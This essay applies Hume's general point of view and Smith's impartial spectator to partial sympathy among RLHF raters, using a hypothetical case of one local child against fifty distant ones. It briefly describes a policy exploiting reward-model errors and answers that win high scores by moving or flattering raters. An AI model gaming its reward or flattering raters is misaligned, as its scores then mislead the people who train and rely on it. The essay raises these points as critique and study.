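# Correcting partial sympathy in human feedback used to train AI values

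## What is partial sympathy, and how does human feedback train an AI system?

Partial sympathy is the tendency to feel more for people who live nearby, whose story we know in detail, or who resemble us than for others whose need is just as great. Philosophers have worked on it since the eighteenth century, when David Hume and Adam Smith based morality on sympathy and so had to explain how such an uneven feeling could support fair judgments. It also matters to AI developers, because they train language models (the systems behind chatbots) partly on human approval. The people who compare or score a model's outputs for training, known as raters, bring their own sympathies to the task.

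In a hypothetical case, a user with $5,000 to spend on medical treatment for children asks a chatbot for advice, and a rater compares two answers. The first recommends giving the money to the family of Ellie, a six-year-old in the user's town who is losing her sight. It mentions that she draws horses and now has to hold the paper against her nose. The second recommends a programme that treats the same disease in a distant country, where $5,000 would treat fifty children. It gives the cost per child and no names. Both answers are accurate and equally well written, and each of these children will go blind unless this money pays for treatment, but the rater prefers the first answer.

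The rater may believe, perhaps rightly, that people owe more to their neighbours than to strangers, so that choice does not prove a bias. It would be better evidence of bias if the rater's verdict changed when someone altered a detail that doesn't affect what any child stands to lose. The case contains three such details, and all of them make the rater more likely to choose Ellie.

### Nearness, vividness and similarity

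If we moved Ellie to another continent but kept the horses and the sheet of paper, only her distance would change. Hume observed in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that we sympathise more with people close to us than with people far away, with acquaintances than with strangers, and with our countrymen than with foreigners.

We can test the effect of vividness by returning Ellie to the town but removing her name, age and drawings, so that the answer recommends helping "a local child with an eye disease". Hume wrote that the imagination responds more to the particular than to the general. Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), held that our sorrow at another's pain is proportionate to the liveliness with which we conceive it. He also noticed that a general lament, with no cause given, stirs more curiosity than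 fellow-feeling, and that we feel rather little until we know what has happened to the person. The first answer describes what has happened to Ellie, while the second gives a total.

Similarity depends on who the rater is. In *Of the love of fame*, another section of the *Treatise*, Hume remarked that similar manners, character, country or language make sympathy easier. A rater who grew up where the distant programme works might lean towards the fifty children for the same reason that another rater leans towards Ellie. The vivid details, by contrast, are the same for every rater.

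The number of children is a different sort of detail. Fifty children going blind is a greater loss than one child going blind, so a rater who considers the number is considering how much is at stake.

Hume also proposed a mechanism that connects the three biases. When we see the outward signs of a feeling in someone else, we form an idea of that feeling. The idea is at first fainter than the feeling itself, but it can become the feeling if it gains enough force. That force comes from our awareness of ourselves, which is always vivid. Anything related to us by resemblance, closeness, blood or acquaintance takes on some of that vividness. On this account, nearness and similarity work by making another person's feelings vivid to us. A well-told story can presumably have some of the same effect on a reader with no tie to the child. Real cases tend to combine these details, so an experimenter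 who wants to know which bias is operating has to vary them one at a time.

### Sympathy, empathy and moral approval

"Sympathy" in this older sense means coming to share or imagine another's feelings. Hume emphasized sharing, and compared the way feelings pass between people to the way motion passes between strings wound to the same pitch. Smith put more weight on imagination. He argued that we cannot sense what our brother suffers on the rack, so we have to picture ourselves in his place. We can therefore feel an emotion on behalf of someone who does not feel it himself, such as a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings. Smith's version fits the rater well, because the rater meets no child and has only a few lines of text to work from.

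The modern word for most of this is "empathy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Before that, writers used "sympathy". Psychologists now reserve "sympathy" for concern about someone in need, which does not require sharing the person's feeling. They also distinguish empathy from emotional contagion, which is catching a mood without noticing that it came from others, and from personal distress, which is feeling bad on one's own account because of another's trouble. Smith used "compassion" only for fellow-feeling with sorrow, and "sympathy" for fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and resentment. The match with "empathy" is loose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) warns, but the same entry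 credits the recent critics of empathy Jesse Prinz and Paul Bloom with rediscovering the bias Hume had seen.

Sympathy mattered so much to Hume and Smith because both were sentimentalists, meaning they thought moral judgments rest on suitably corrected feelings of approval and disapproval. Hume argued that when a person's character tends to benefit others, we share those others' pleasure by sympathy and so approve of the character. The rationalists of the period disagreed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Samuel Clarke thought the wrongness of killing an innocent person was as evident to reason as the fact that three times three is nine.

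That definition depends heavily on the words "suitably corrected." Hume raised a problem for his own account, since sympathy fades with distance, yet we approve of the same virtues equally in China and in England. He replied that we judge from a general point of view, a shared standpoint from which we consider how a person's character usually affects the people around them. Smith appealed to an impartial spectator, an imagined judge who is informed and sympathetic but has no stake in the matter. A rater who picks the better of two answers also expresses approval, but nothing guarantees that the rater has first taken up either standpoint.

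### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer when they compare them. Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict the next word from a vast body of text. Such a model tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so they first train it further on examples of good answers. The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Given the question about the $5,000, the policy might produce the answer about Ellie, the answer about the programme, or many others, each with some probability. Developers sample two or more of these answers.

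Raters then compare the samples. Comparison is popular because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out several decisions that developers make about this task. They choose the raters and write their instructions, which may ask for the less harmful response, the more helpful one or just the one the rater likes. They also decide how to check the work and, if several raters have judged the same pair, how to combine the verdicts, such as by majority vote.

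No team of raters could judge every response that a policy produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is typically another language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for any response to any prompt. The standard way to fit it relies on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

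P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 raters in 100 preferred the answer about Ellie, the best-fitting scores for that pair would place it about one point ahead. Only the difference between scores matters, because adding ten points to every score would not change any probability.

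The formula has no term for the rater's reason, so a one-point lead looks the same whether it comes from pity for a named child or from clearer prose. To tell these causes apart, a developer would need other comparisons in which the name and the prose vary separately.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In full, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

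average reward − τ × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The divergence measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and the positive number τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift and learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, trains the policy directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

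Developers hope this process will give the model some sympathy. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to stop overthinking it, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and some rest. Lambert credits RLHF with much of the warmth that people now expect from chatbots. Removing the raters' sympathy from the data would lose that warmth, so any correction has to address the unevenness of the sympathy while preserving the sympathy itself.

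### What current practice adds

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and Lambert says this method has taken a growing share of the effort. No program can check an answer about how someone ought to spend $5,000 on sick children, so for questions like that developers still depend on somebody's judgment of which answer is better.

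Another model often does the judging. In constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise draft answers. It also picks the better of two answers, and these comparisons can replace human ones. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, its Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models to refer to its written safety policies. A newer method is to grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that is often written by a model for a specific prompt, with a weight on each item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) still describes RLHF as the predominant approach, but presents rubrics as a move from a single unexplained score to explicit criteria.

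In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, one model receives the full constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, reads several candidate responses, writes two or three sentences of reasoning, and then picks the best response. In a separate task, a model grades every response on every rubric item, and the researchers can openly adjust each item's weight.

A rubric helps in the $5,000 case because a developer could include an item that checks whether the answer gives equal weight to each child's sight, wherever the child lives. Anyone could read that item and dispute it. But someone has to think of including it, and both answers would get full marks under a rubric that covers only accuracy, clarity and tone. The model that does the grading isn't neutral either, since it learned from human writing and very often from earlier human comparisons.

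### The rater, the user and the affected party

Three standpoints are easy to confuse. The rater compares responses for training. The user asks the question and reads the reply. An affected party is anyone whose interests the response bears on, whether or not they use or rate the model. Ellie and each of the fifty children abroad are affected parties.

Ellie lives near the user but may live far from the rater. If the rater lives on a third continent, Ellie and the fifty children could be equally remote from the rater, and a preference for the first answer would have to come from vividness, similarity, or the rater's sense of what the user would like to hear. The last of these is also sympathy, but for the user, whose question the rater sees on the screen.

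One person can hold more than one of these positions. A user who asks for medical advice is also the main affected party, and a user who clicks a thumbs-up button is also a rater if those clicks are used in training. The distant children are only affected parties. They don't write prompts or compare responses, so their interests enter the training data only if a rater or the author of a principle thinks of them.

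Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, asked whose values a reward model encodes when it learns from the pooled choices of many crowdworkers. They quote an earlier proposal for reward modelling, which describes the approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". The method can use either impartial or partial feedback, and it has no step that converts one into the other.

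How much a rater's partiality matters also depends on the rater's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, and then a designer who spots a biased verdict can overrule it. They may supply evidence, either about some fact or about what a community believes. Bias can distort evidence about the fact, but a survey of the community's beliefs ought to record it. Or raters may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the population with a right to settle how the system behaves. This third role is the most awkward in the $5,000 case, because a representative sample of the user's country would include people like Ellie's neighbours but not the families of the fifty children.

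Does a model trained on comparisons like this one inherit the raters' partial sympathy, so that it too favours the child who is near, vivid or similar? If so, could developers correct the bias by applying the standard of an impartial spectator when they collect and combine feedback?

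## How did Hume correct the partiality of sympathy?

Hume corrected the partiality of sympathy by asking people to sympathise from a different position. He traced moral approval to sympathy, so he could not ask them to set sympathy aside and consult some neutral faculty instead.

### How another person's feeling becomes ours

In the *Treatise*, an idea and an impression (a sensation or a felt emotion) can have the same parts and differ only in force, so the idea of another person's feeling can strengthen into the feeling itself. Hume pointed out that people can make themselves feel ill by dwelling on the thought of illness. He believed emotions arise from ideas even more easily than bodily sensations do, because emotions depend more on the mind's own workings.

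We infer another person's feeling from its effects, such as a tone of voice, or from its causes, because we never perceive it directly. Hume said that if he attended one of the more terrible surgical operations, the laying out of the bandages and the heating of the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon began. This inference gives us the faint idea, which nearness, similarity and kinship then strengthen. Even without such ties, we can sympathise a little with anyone, because every passion we notice in others has some parallel in ourselves.

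As evidence, Hume described men of good family who lose their money and leave home to do manual work among strangers. Both their relations and their new neighbours hold them in contempt, yet they find poverty easier to bear after leaving. Hume's explanation was that contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both related to us and nearby, whereas these men's relations are now far away and their neighbours are not kin. The example supports his explanation but doesn't establish it, because, as Hume himself added, the neighbours don't know how far the men have fallen, and that alone might be comfort enough.

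### An objection to basing approval on sympathy

Hume raised an objection to his own theory that approval comes from sympathy. Sympathy weakens with distance, so approval should too, but it apparently doesn't. In Hume's words, "The sympathy varies without a variation in our esteem." The objector concludes that esteem must have some other source.

Hume first replied that the same difficulty faces anyone who derives morality from feelings of any kind, since nobody gets as lively a pleasure from the virtues of an ancient Greek as from those of a close friend. That reply does not answer a rationalist, who never derived esteem from feeling, and it shows only that other theories share the difficulty. His real answer was that esteem follows the sympathy we would feel from a fixed position, regardless of what we feel from our own.

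### The general point of view

To correct for partiality, the person judging first disregards his own situation. In Hume's words, "we fix on some steady and general points of view". It no longer matters whether the people affected by someone's character are the judge's friends or strangers, countrymen or foreigners. He also sets aside his own interests, so he does not blame a man for opposing him when that man had interests of his own to protect.

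Hume told the judge to leave his own position and sympathise with those who have "any commerce with the person we consider", which usually means family, friends and others who deal with that person regularly. If the person's character tends to benefit or please these people, the judge approves of it. The person's own interest counts too, because we admire qualities such as prudence and industry that mainly help their owner. Hume chose these people because spectators' own interests differ, but every spectator can consider the interests of the same people, such as a man's children.

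The judge also considers the effects a character usually has, even if bad luck has prevented them. A generous man in a dungeon can help nobody, but Hume wrote that "Virtue in rags is still virtue". This raised a second objection to his theory. If we approve of a virtue through sympathy with the people it benefits, our approval should disappear when it benefits nobody. Hume answered that the imagination follows general rules in moving from a cause to its usual effect, just as we can admire a well-planned house while knowing that no one will ever live in it. Virtue that succeeds gives us a livelier pleasure, but we don't call it greater virtue, because we know bad luck could have made it useless.

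Hume's reason for this correction is practical. A man who lives far away today may soon be a close acquaintance, and everyone we talk to stands in a different relation to him. Hume thought we could never "converse together on any reasonable terms" if each of us praised and blamed people only as they appeared from our own position. This problem can arise even when no one is selfish. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, gives the example of two parents. My sympathy with my child may lead me to object to how you treat him, even though you acted out of sympathy with yours.

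Hume called such clashes "contradictions", although two people who report different feelings have not contradicted each other. Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, proposes that the clashes only feel like contradictions, and that people move towards a steadier standpoint to get rid of this uncomfortable feeling. If Loeb is right, people can begin to correct their judgments without first reflecting on morality.

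Hume compared the correction to the way we allow for distance when judging what we see. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look if we came nearer. Objects also seem to shrink with distance, but we don't say they actually shrink. Sayre-McCord extends the comparison to colour. We call a thing red because of how it looks to people with normal sight in daylight, and we might have settled on a different standard if our eyes had been sensitive to ultraviolet light. Colour is the better comparison because we can check an object's size with a ruler, whereas Hume had no measure of virtue apart from the reactions of suitably placed spectators.

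### Correcting what we say and correcting what we feel

In Hume's example, a master may feel more affection for his hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books. He doesn't say that the servant has the more praiseworthy character, because he knows that if he were as close to Brutus as he is to the servant, he would love and admire Brutus much more. His judgment depends on what he would feel in that case, and his actual affection can stay the same.

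Hume admitted that our feelings often stay partial. Experience teaches us to correct them, he wrote, or to correct only our words when the feelings will not change. Later in the *Treatise* he wrote that "the heart does not always take part with those general notions", although they are good enough for conversation, sermons, plays and lectures. He added that we say reason requires impartial conduct, but "'tis seldom we can bring ourselves to it". By "reason" he meant a calm and general passion that rests on a distant view of things, so he was not conceding the rationalists' position.

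Sayre-McCord reads this as a claim that moral judgments grow out of feelings without simply reporting them, though it may look like a description of hypocrisy. Hume had also separated the feelings that shape our taste from those that govern our conduct. In his example, someone may dislike a house because its design is inconvenient for the owner, and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

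The distinction is useful for human feedback because the reward model receives only the rater's choice. A rater who is touched by Ellie's drawings could still choose the answer about the fifty children, just as the master ranks Brutus above the servant he loves. On Hume's account, then, developers could get a corrected verdict without changing how raters feel. But they would have to ask for one, because an instruction to pick whichever answer the rater likes better encourages raters to choose by their uncorrected feelings.

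Hume's correction for distance should also cover vividness. In his later *Enquiry*, Hume compared virtue in an old history book to a fixed star, which may be as bright as the sun to the eye of reason but is too far away to give light or heat. He wrote that we can bring such virtue closer by getting to know the people involved, "or even by an eloquent recital of the case". A vividly told story therefore affects us much as nearness does.

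### Justice as a remedy for partiality

Hume was less hopeful about our moral feelings earlier in the *Treatise*. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he observed that we care most about ourselves, next about our relations and acquaintances, and least about strangers. We also use this pattern to decide what counts as a vice. We blame a man who cares for nobody outside his family, but also one who cares so little for his family that he puts a stranger first when their interests conflict. Our "natural uncultivated ideas of morality" therefore "conform themselves to that partiality" and strengthen it rather than cure it.

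The difficulty becomes serious with property, because others can take our possessions and use them as well as we do, and there are never enough for everyone. Hume thought even the "noble" affection for one's family was almost as bad for a large society as the narrowest selfishness, since a father who wants more for his children comes into conflict with every other father.

Benevolence towards strangers is too weak to settle these conflicts, so the remedy has to be artificial. People come to see that each of them will do better if everyone leaves other people's goods alone. No one has to promise to do so. Hume compared the arrangement to two men rowing a boat, each pulling his oar because the other does, and he thought languages and money had developed in the same gradual way. People keep to the rule out of the same greed that caused the conflicts, because they can satisfy it better by restraining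 it.

The rule has to hold even when it gives a bad result. A good man who returns a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot" acts justly. That one act leaves the public worse off, but everyone gains from the stable system it belongs to. We first establish the system out of self-interest. We come to approve of it morally later, when we see an injustice that does not affect us and share the uneasiness of those it harms. Hume said that this sympathy with the public interest is too weak to control our passions but strong enough to make us approve and disapprove.

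Hume had one remedy for the way we judge people and another, justice, for the way we divide goods. Justice offers little help with the $5,000 case, even though the case is about dividing a scarce good. The money belongs to the user, and rules of property leave him free to spend it on either Ellie or the programme. A convention that people keep for mutual advantage also gives no obvious protection to those who have nothing to offer in return. Sayre-McCord mentions, as a weakness of Hume's account, that justice does not cover the weak.

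### From sympathy to humanity

Hume reworked his moral theory in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes the book as partly a more accessible version of the *Treatise*, with some important differences. One concerns the origin of fellow-feeling. In a note to the *Enquiry*, Hume called it needless to ask why we have "humanity or a fellow-feeling with others". He was content to treat it as a basic principle of human nature, since experience shows that we have it.

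In the new book, humanity also supports the shared standpoint. Someone who calls another man vicious or depraved expects his audience to agree, so he must set aside his private situation and speak from a point of view he shares with them. Humanity makes this possible because, though it may be weaker than vanity or ambition, everyone has it: "the humanity of one man is the humanity of every one". Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, is unconvinced. If "humanity" means sympathy after correction, Hume still has to show that the correction makes different people's sympathy agree. If it means benevolence, people plainly have different amounts of it.

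Another reading, which Ben-Moshe takes from Jacqueline Taylor, gives discussion a larger role. On this reading, people in the *Enquiry* build a common standpoint by talking and arguing about the characters they have known. Hume wrote that the more we converse with others, the more familiar we become with "general preferences and distinctions". He also wrote that the exchange of sentiments in conversation "makes us form" a general standard, but Ben-Moshe warns that this phrase could mean either that we reach the standard by conversing or only that we need a standard in order to converse.

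### Why the judge is not an ideal observer

Hume often appealed to the feelings of a spectator who considers the effects that a type of character usually has on a limited group of people. Some readers have taken this spectator to be an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who would know everything relevant, be completely impartial, and respond to a character's actual effects on everyone. Roderick Firth described an all-knowing judge of this kind in 1952. Sayre-McCord argues that these readers are mistaken, and that Hume was right not to set so high a standard.

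Sayre-McCord defends the lower standard on the grounds that people need a standard they can use to settle their disagreements. None of us can become an ideal observer, so we would have to guess at the observer's reactions. Sayre-McCord thinks our guesses would almost certainly conflict, just as we already disagree about how someone's character has affected everyone in the world. We can agree far more easily on whether a woman's honesty tends to benefit those who deal with her.

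He grants that this doesn't settle the matter, because our best guesses might be close enough. Simon Blackburn suggested to him a compromise in which the observer responds to the usual consequences of a type of character and ignores the accidental ones. The argument is also weaker when everyone already knows the remote effects. In the $5,000 case, the rater knows the programme would save the sight of fifty children, so the difficulty of tracing consequences is no reason to ignore this one.

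Other critics doubt that even Hume's modest standpoint would produce agreement. Ben-Moshe collects several of their objections. A man may show different sides of his character to his friends and his colleagues, and the people around him may be prejudiced. Stephen Darwall adds that a spectator's sympathy with those people will depend on how close he is to them, which brings back the variation Hume was trying to remove. Rachel Cohon responds that Hume only wanted to explain why moral judgments tend to agree, not to justify them. Ben-Moshe replies that Hume spoke of a right and a wrong taste in morals, so he must have cared which judgments were correct.

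He models his own two-stage solution on Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), in which the joint verdict of good critics sets the standard of beauty. First, each spectator sympathises with at least some of the people in some of the circles the person being judged moves in. These might include family, friends and colleagues, or all the citizens if the person is a ruler. The spectators then talk to one another. Someone who has heard from the colleagues can correct someone who has heard only from the friends. By comparing reactions, each spectator can also find out how much their own distance has affected them. They aim for full and unbiased knowledge of how the person's character affects all the circles, which no single spectator is likely to reach.

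This standard is more ideal than Sayre-McCord would allow, and Ben-Moshe presents it as a reconstruction that goes beyond what Hume wrote. It explains how partial people could improve on their separate judgments, but the improvement depends on who takes part. If a hundred spectators had all sympathised only with the man's friends, they would agree with one another but still know nothing of how he treats his colleagues.

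### People outside the circle

Ben-Moshe's spectators consider every circle a person moves in, but that person's conduct can also harm people outside all of them. The philosopher Erin Kelly raised this worry in an exchange with Loeb. She was concerned about outsiders we care less about, people we see as lesser because of prejudice, and people we are never aware of.

On Loeb's reading, Hume's spectator sympathises as though he were one of the person's own family or friends. This answers Darwall's objection, since all spectators now judge from the same position. It also helps some of the people whom nobody notices. A prisoner held in secret still has relatives, friends or fellow prisoners, and his character is good or bad according to how it would seem to them. Loeb's reading does less for the victims of prejudice. A prejudiced spectator might judge better from the position of a victim's family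 and friends, but only if they don't share his prejudice.

Loeb accepts that Hume's standpoint favours the circle over outsiders. Because all human beings resemble one another, the judge feels something for everyone whom a character typically affects, but he feels most for members of the circle, less for their countrymen and least for foreigners. Loeb calls this a weighted universalism. It is impartial only in that the judge's own ties no longer count. Loeb finds this appealing because he thinks a sound morality should allow some partiality.

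In the *Enquiry*, Hume wrote that when two countries' interests conflict, we judge a statesman by what he does for his own country, "without regard to the prejudice [harm] which he brings on its enemies and rivals". He thought that mankind does better when people work for their own communities than when they pursue a vague good of the whole species. This claim about consequences seems weakest where the harm to the other country is large and easy to foresee.

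Sayre-McCord says that those who want to count everyone have to explain what reason we have to care about people for whom we feel no sympathy or other sentiment. This demand doesn't apply to the fifty children, since on Hume's theory anyone can sympathise with them to some degree.

Suppose one rater lives in Ellie's town, another lives in the country where the programme works, and both take up the standpoint Loeb describes. Both now judge from the position of the user's family and friends, so where they live should no longer make them disagree. But both will give Ellie's sight more weight than that of any one child abroad, and whether they still prefer the answer about her depends on how much more. Hume judged characters and did not add up benefits, but if we do, fifty distant children outweigh Ellie as long as each counts more than one fiftieth as much as she does. Neither Hume nor Loeb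 says how to set that weight.

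## How does Adam Smith's impartial spectator correct it?

Hume's judge takes the viewpoint of the people around the person he is judging, which leaves the fifty distant children at a disadvantage. Adam Smith's impartial spectator has no connection to anyone involved. Smith argued that we each learn to imagine this spectator by living among people who judge us. The spectator still judges by sympathy, but Smith understood sympathy differently from Hume.

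### Imagining another person's situation

Hume thought sympathy gives us a copy of another person's feeling, while Smith thought it gives us the feeling we think we would have in that person's situation. Smith supported this with the example of anger. When we see a man in a rage and don't know what provoked him, we rarely become angry ourselves. We can see the danger to the people he is threatening, so we take their side. We can share his anger only after we learn what they did to him.

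Smith could also explain why we blush for a rude man who feels no embarrassment. We blush at the thought of behaving that way ourselves. Hume had noticed the same thing, but because the man has no embarrassment for us to copy, Hume had to explain our blushing by the imagination's general rules.

*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) separates two accounts Smith gave of what we imagine when we sympathise. Early in Smith's book, we imagine being ourselves in the other person's place. A mother who hears her sick baby moan adds her own fear of what the illness may lead to, though the baby feels only its present discomfort. Near the end, Smith wrote that when I sympathise with you over the death of your only son, I consider what I would suffer "if I was really you", with your character and not mine. The first way of sympathising leaves more room for bias towards people like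 ourselves. A rater who imagines going blind in familiar surroundings comes close to imagining Ellie's life, but would need to learn how the fifty children live to imagine being one of them.

Smith argues that we approve of someone's feeling when we notice that it matches what we imagine we would feel in their place. If a man grieves about as much as we think we would, we find his grief proper. If he laughs louder or longer at a joke than we think it deserves, we disapprove. Hume objected that sharing someone's grief is painful, whereas approval is always pleasant. Smith replied in a note that the shared grief is painful but noticing the match is pleasant, and that approval is this pleasant feeling.

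We can also approve without feeling much. Smith imagined a stranger who passes us in the street in great distress, having just heard that his father is dead. We may be busy and feel almost nothing, but we approve of his grief because we know from experience that we would share it if we took the time to picture his situation. Smith called this "conditional sympathy" and used it to explain judgments like Hume's verdict on Brutus.

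Smith's spectator has to imagine "every little circumstance of distress" that the sufferer might face. The horses and the sheet of paper are circumstances of this kind, so a rater who attends to them is doing what Smith recommended. But the rater has no such details about the other fifty children. Smith's account suggests adding some, rather than removing the details about Ellie, and relying on conditional sympathy where the rater can't imagine the children's situation.

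### How we come to imagine the spectator

Spectators feel less than the sufferer does, however hard they try, because they keep remembering that they are safe. The sufferer wants them to share his feeling, but they can do so only if he lowers it to a level they can reach. He finds that level by picturing how his situation looks to them, and this calms him. Smith observed that we compose ourselves a little for a friend, more for an acquaintance, and most for a group of strangers.

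Smith thought we learn to judge ourselves by seeing how others respond to us. Someone who grew up alone could no more consider whether his conduct was proper than whether his face was beautiful. In society, he finds a mirror in the "countenance and behaviour of those he lives with". He sees which of his feelings they share and which disgust them, and begins to examine himself as they would. Smith describes him as dividing himself into two people, one who acts and one who watches and judges.

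But real spectators often judge badly. They may not know why we acted, or they may stand to gain or lose by what we did. We find this out when people blame us for things we never did, or praise us for motives we never had. We then start to imagine how we would look to someone who knew the facts and had no stake in them. When two people's interests conflict, this spectator sees the matter "with the eyes of a third person".

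Like Hume, Smith compared this correction with the way we judge size. From his desk, a huge landscape of woods and mountains looked no bigger than his small window. He could compare its size fairly with that of his room only by imagining himself about equally far from both. We do this so often that we no longer notice, and Smith thought we correct for our own interests in much the same way.

### Wanting to deserve praise

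Smith thought that people want both to be praised and to be praiseworthy, so they don't settle for the approval of those around them. To be praiseworthy is to be a proper object of praise, whether or not anyone gives it. He thought a woman who wears make-up should take little pride in compliments on her complexion. Someone who has acted well in secret can take comfort from knowing how others would regard him if they were better informed.

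Smith wrote that when the people around us judge us, we can appeal their judgment to the imagined spectator. The appeal sometimes fails. Smith told the story of Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse put to death for murdering his son. When a monk at the execution urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk could believe him guilty. If everyone condemns us, Smith wrote, the spectator within us judges in our favour "with fear and hesitation", and we may be able to appeal only to God.

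We depend more on other people's opinions when we are in doubt. Smith remarked that mathematicians, who can prove their results, hardly mind when the public ignores them, whereas poets suffer badly from a poor reception because nobody can prove that a poem is good. Advice about the $5,000 is also hard to prove good.

RLHF trains a policy to obtain praise, in Smith's sense, whether or not its answers deserve it. Smith wrote that a man who has bribed all his judges can't be sure he was in the right, even if they decide for him unanimously. In the same way, a high score is poor evidence that an answer is good if the answer got it by moving or flattering the raters.

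### The earthquake and the little finger

Smith asked readers to suppose that an earthquake had swallowed up all of China. A humane man in Europe, with no connection to the country, hears the news. He says how sorry he is, reflects on the uncertainty of life, and perhaps considers the effect on European trade. Then he goes back to his business or amusements. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he will sleep soundly after the destruction of a hundred million people he has never seen.

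Smith then asked whether this man would let the hundred million die to save his finger. He answered that human nature "startles with horror at the thought", and that the world had never produced a villain capable of it. Since the man would not choose according to his absurdly unequal feelings, something must correct his choice.

Smith thought that "reason, principle, conscience" could overcome self-love, which the "feeble spark of benevolence" was too weak to do. He identified all three with the imagined spectator, who reminds the man that he is only one of the multitude and no better than anyone else in it. Smith's answer also relies on feeling. He said that the man is moved by a stronger love, the love of what is honourable and of the dignity of his own character, and could not bear to deserve the resentment of mankind. The desire to be praiseworthy therefore motivates him to correct his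 partiality, and imagining the spectator's view shows him what would deserve praise.

If that is right, the man spares China for the sake of his own character, which may seem the wrong reason. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* discusses a related objection from the philosopher Nick Zangwill, who argues that we sometimes do things because they are right, not because we want anyone to approve of them. Smith can partly answer this, because a man who wants to be praiseworthy has to care about what makes conduct deserve praise, which here means giving a hundred million lives their proper weight. He would still want to be praiseworthy even if nobody ever found out what he did. But Smith says that love of our neighbour is not what moves the man, so those who think it should be will remain dissatisfied.

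The spectator does not simply add up benefits either. Smith thought a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if he would gain far more than the rich man lost. Ben-Moshe therefore rejects John Rawls's reading, in which the spectator merges everyone's desires into one system and maximises their satisfaction.

Unlike the man in Europe, who stands to lose a finger, a rater comparing the two answers about the $5,000 has nothing of their own at stake, since Ellie and the fifty children are all other people. The earthquake example concerns self-love, so it doesn't show how Smith's spectator would choose between a child nearby and children far away.

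### Smith's order of benevolence

Smith discussed that choice in a part of the book he added in 1790, the year he died. He wrote that nature recommends people to our care in a certain order. We come first ourselves, then the family we live with, then more distant relations. Friends, colleagues and neighbours also have claims on us, as do people who have helped us and people in great misfortune. Among societies, our own country comes first.

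Smith explained most of this order of affection by habit. What we call affection "is in reality nothing but habitual sympathy", so brothers who grow up in different countries feel less for each other than brothers who share a home. We also know better how things will affect the people we live with. The spectator approves of this partiality within limits. Smith thought that a father who felt no more for his own child than for anyone else's would seem unnatural, and that we would condemn him. Similarly, he thought a British subject would not be a good citizen if he always put French prosperity first because France had perhaps three times as many inhabitants as Britain.

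Smith's main defence of the order is that people do the most good where they have the most power and understanding. He saw no point in being distressed about strangers whom "we can neither serve nor hurt". He thought our good will could extend to the whole universe, but he left the care of universal happiness to God.

This defence is weak in the $5,000 case, because the user can help the distant children and knows what the money would do. Ellie's claim is also weaker if the user has never met her, because they then have no habitual sympathy between them and she is only a neighbour. Smith said that we owe neighbours "certain small good offices" before other people, but saving one child's sight instead of fifty others' is not a small office. Still, he refused to give a rule for cases where our affections conflict. He wrote that we must leave the decision to the imagined spectator, who will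 never deceive us if we listen carefully.

### When the spectator is far away

Smith thought our moral feelings are most likely to go wrong when an indulgent, partial spectator is nearby and an impartial one is far away. When two nations are at war, for example, only neutral countries can judge them impartially, but they are so distant that nobody pays attention to them. Each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his hostility and applaud an ambassador who cheats the enemy. Smith thought political and religious factions were often worse. He advised individuals to spend time with strangers, even after a misfortune, because friends make too many allowances.

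The spectator can also fail us when no one else is present. When we are about to act, passion makes our own interests look large, and we get only glimpses of how things would look to someone else. Afterwards we are calmer, but thinking badly of ourselves is so unpleasant that we avoid the evidence, or even try to revive the anger that justified what we did. Smith said that this self-deceit causes half the disorders of human life. He also used it to argue against his teacher Francis Hutcheson, who believed that we perceive right and wrong through a special moral sense. Smith argued that such a sense should judge our own motives more accurately than other people's, since they are closer to us, but we actually judge our own less accurately.

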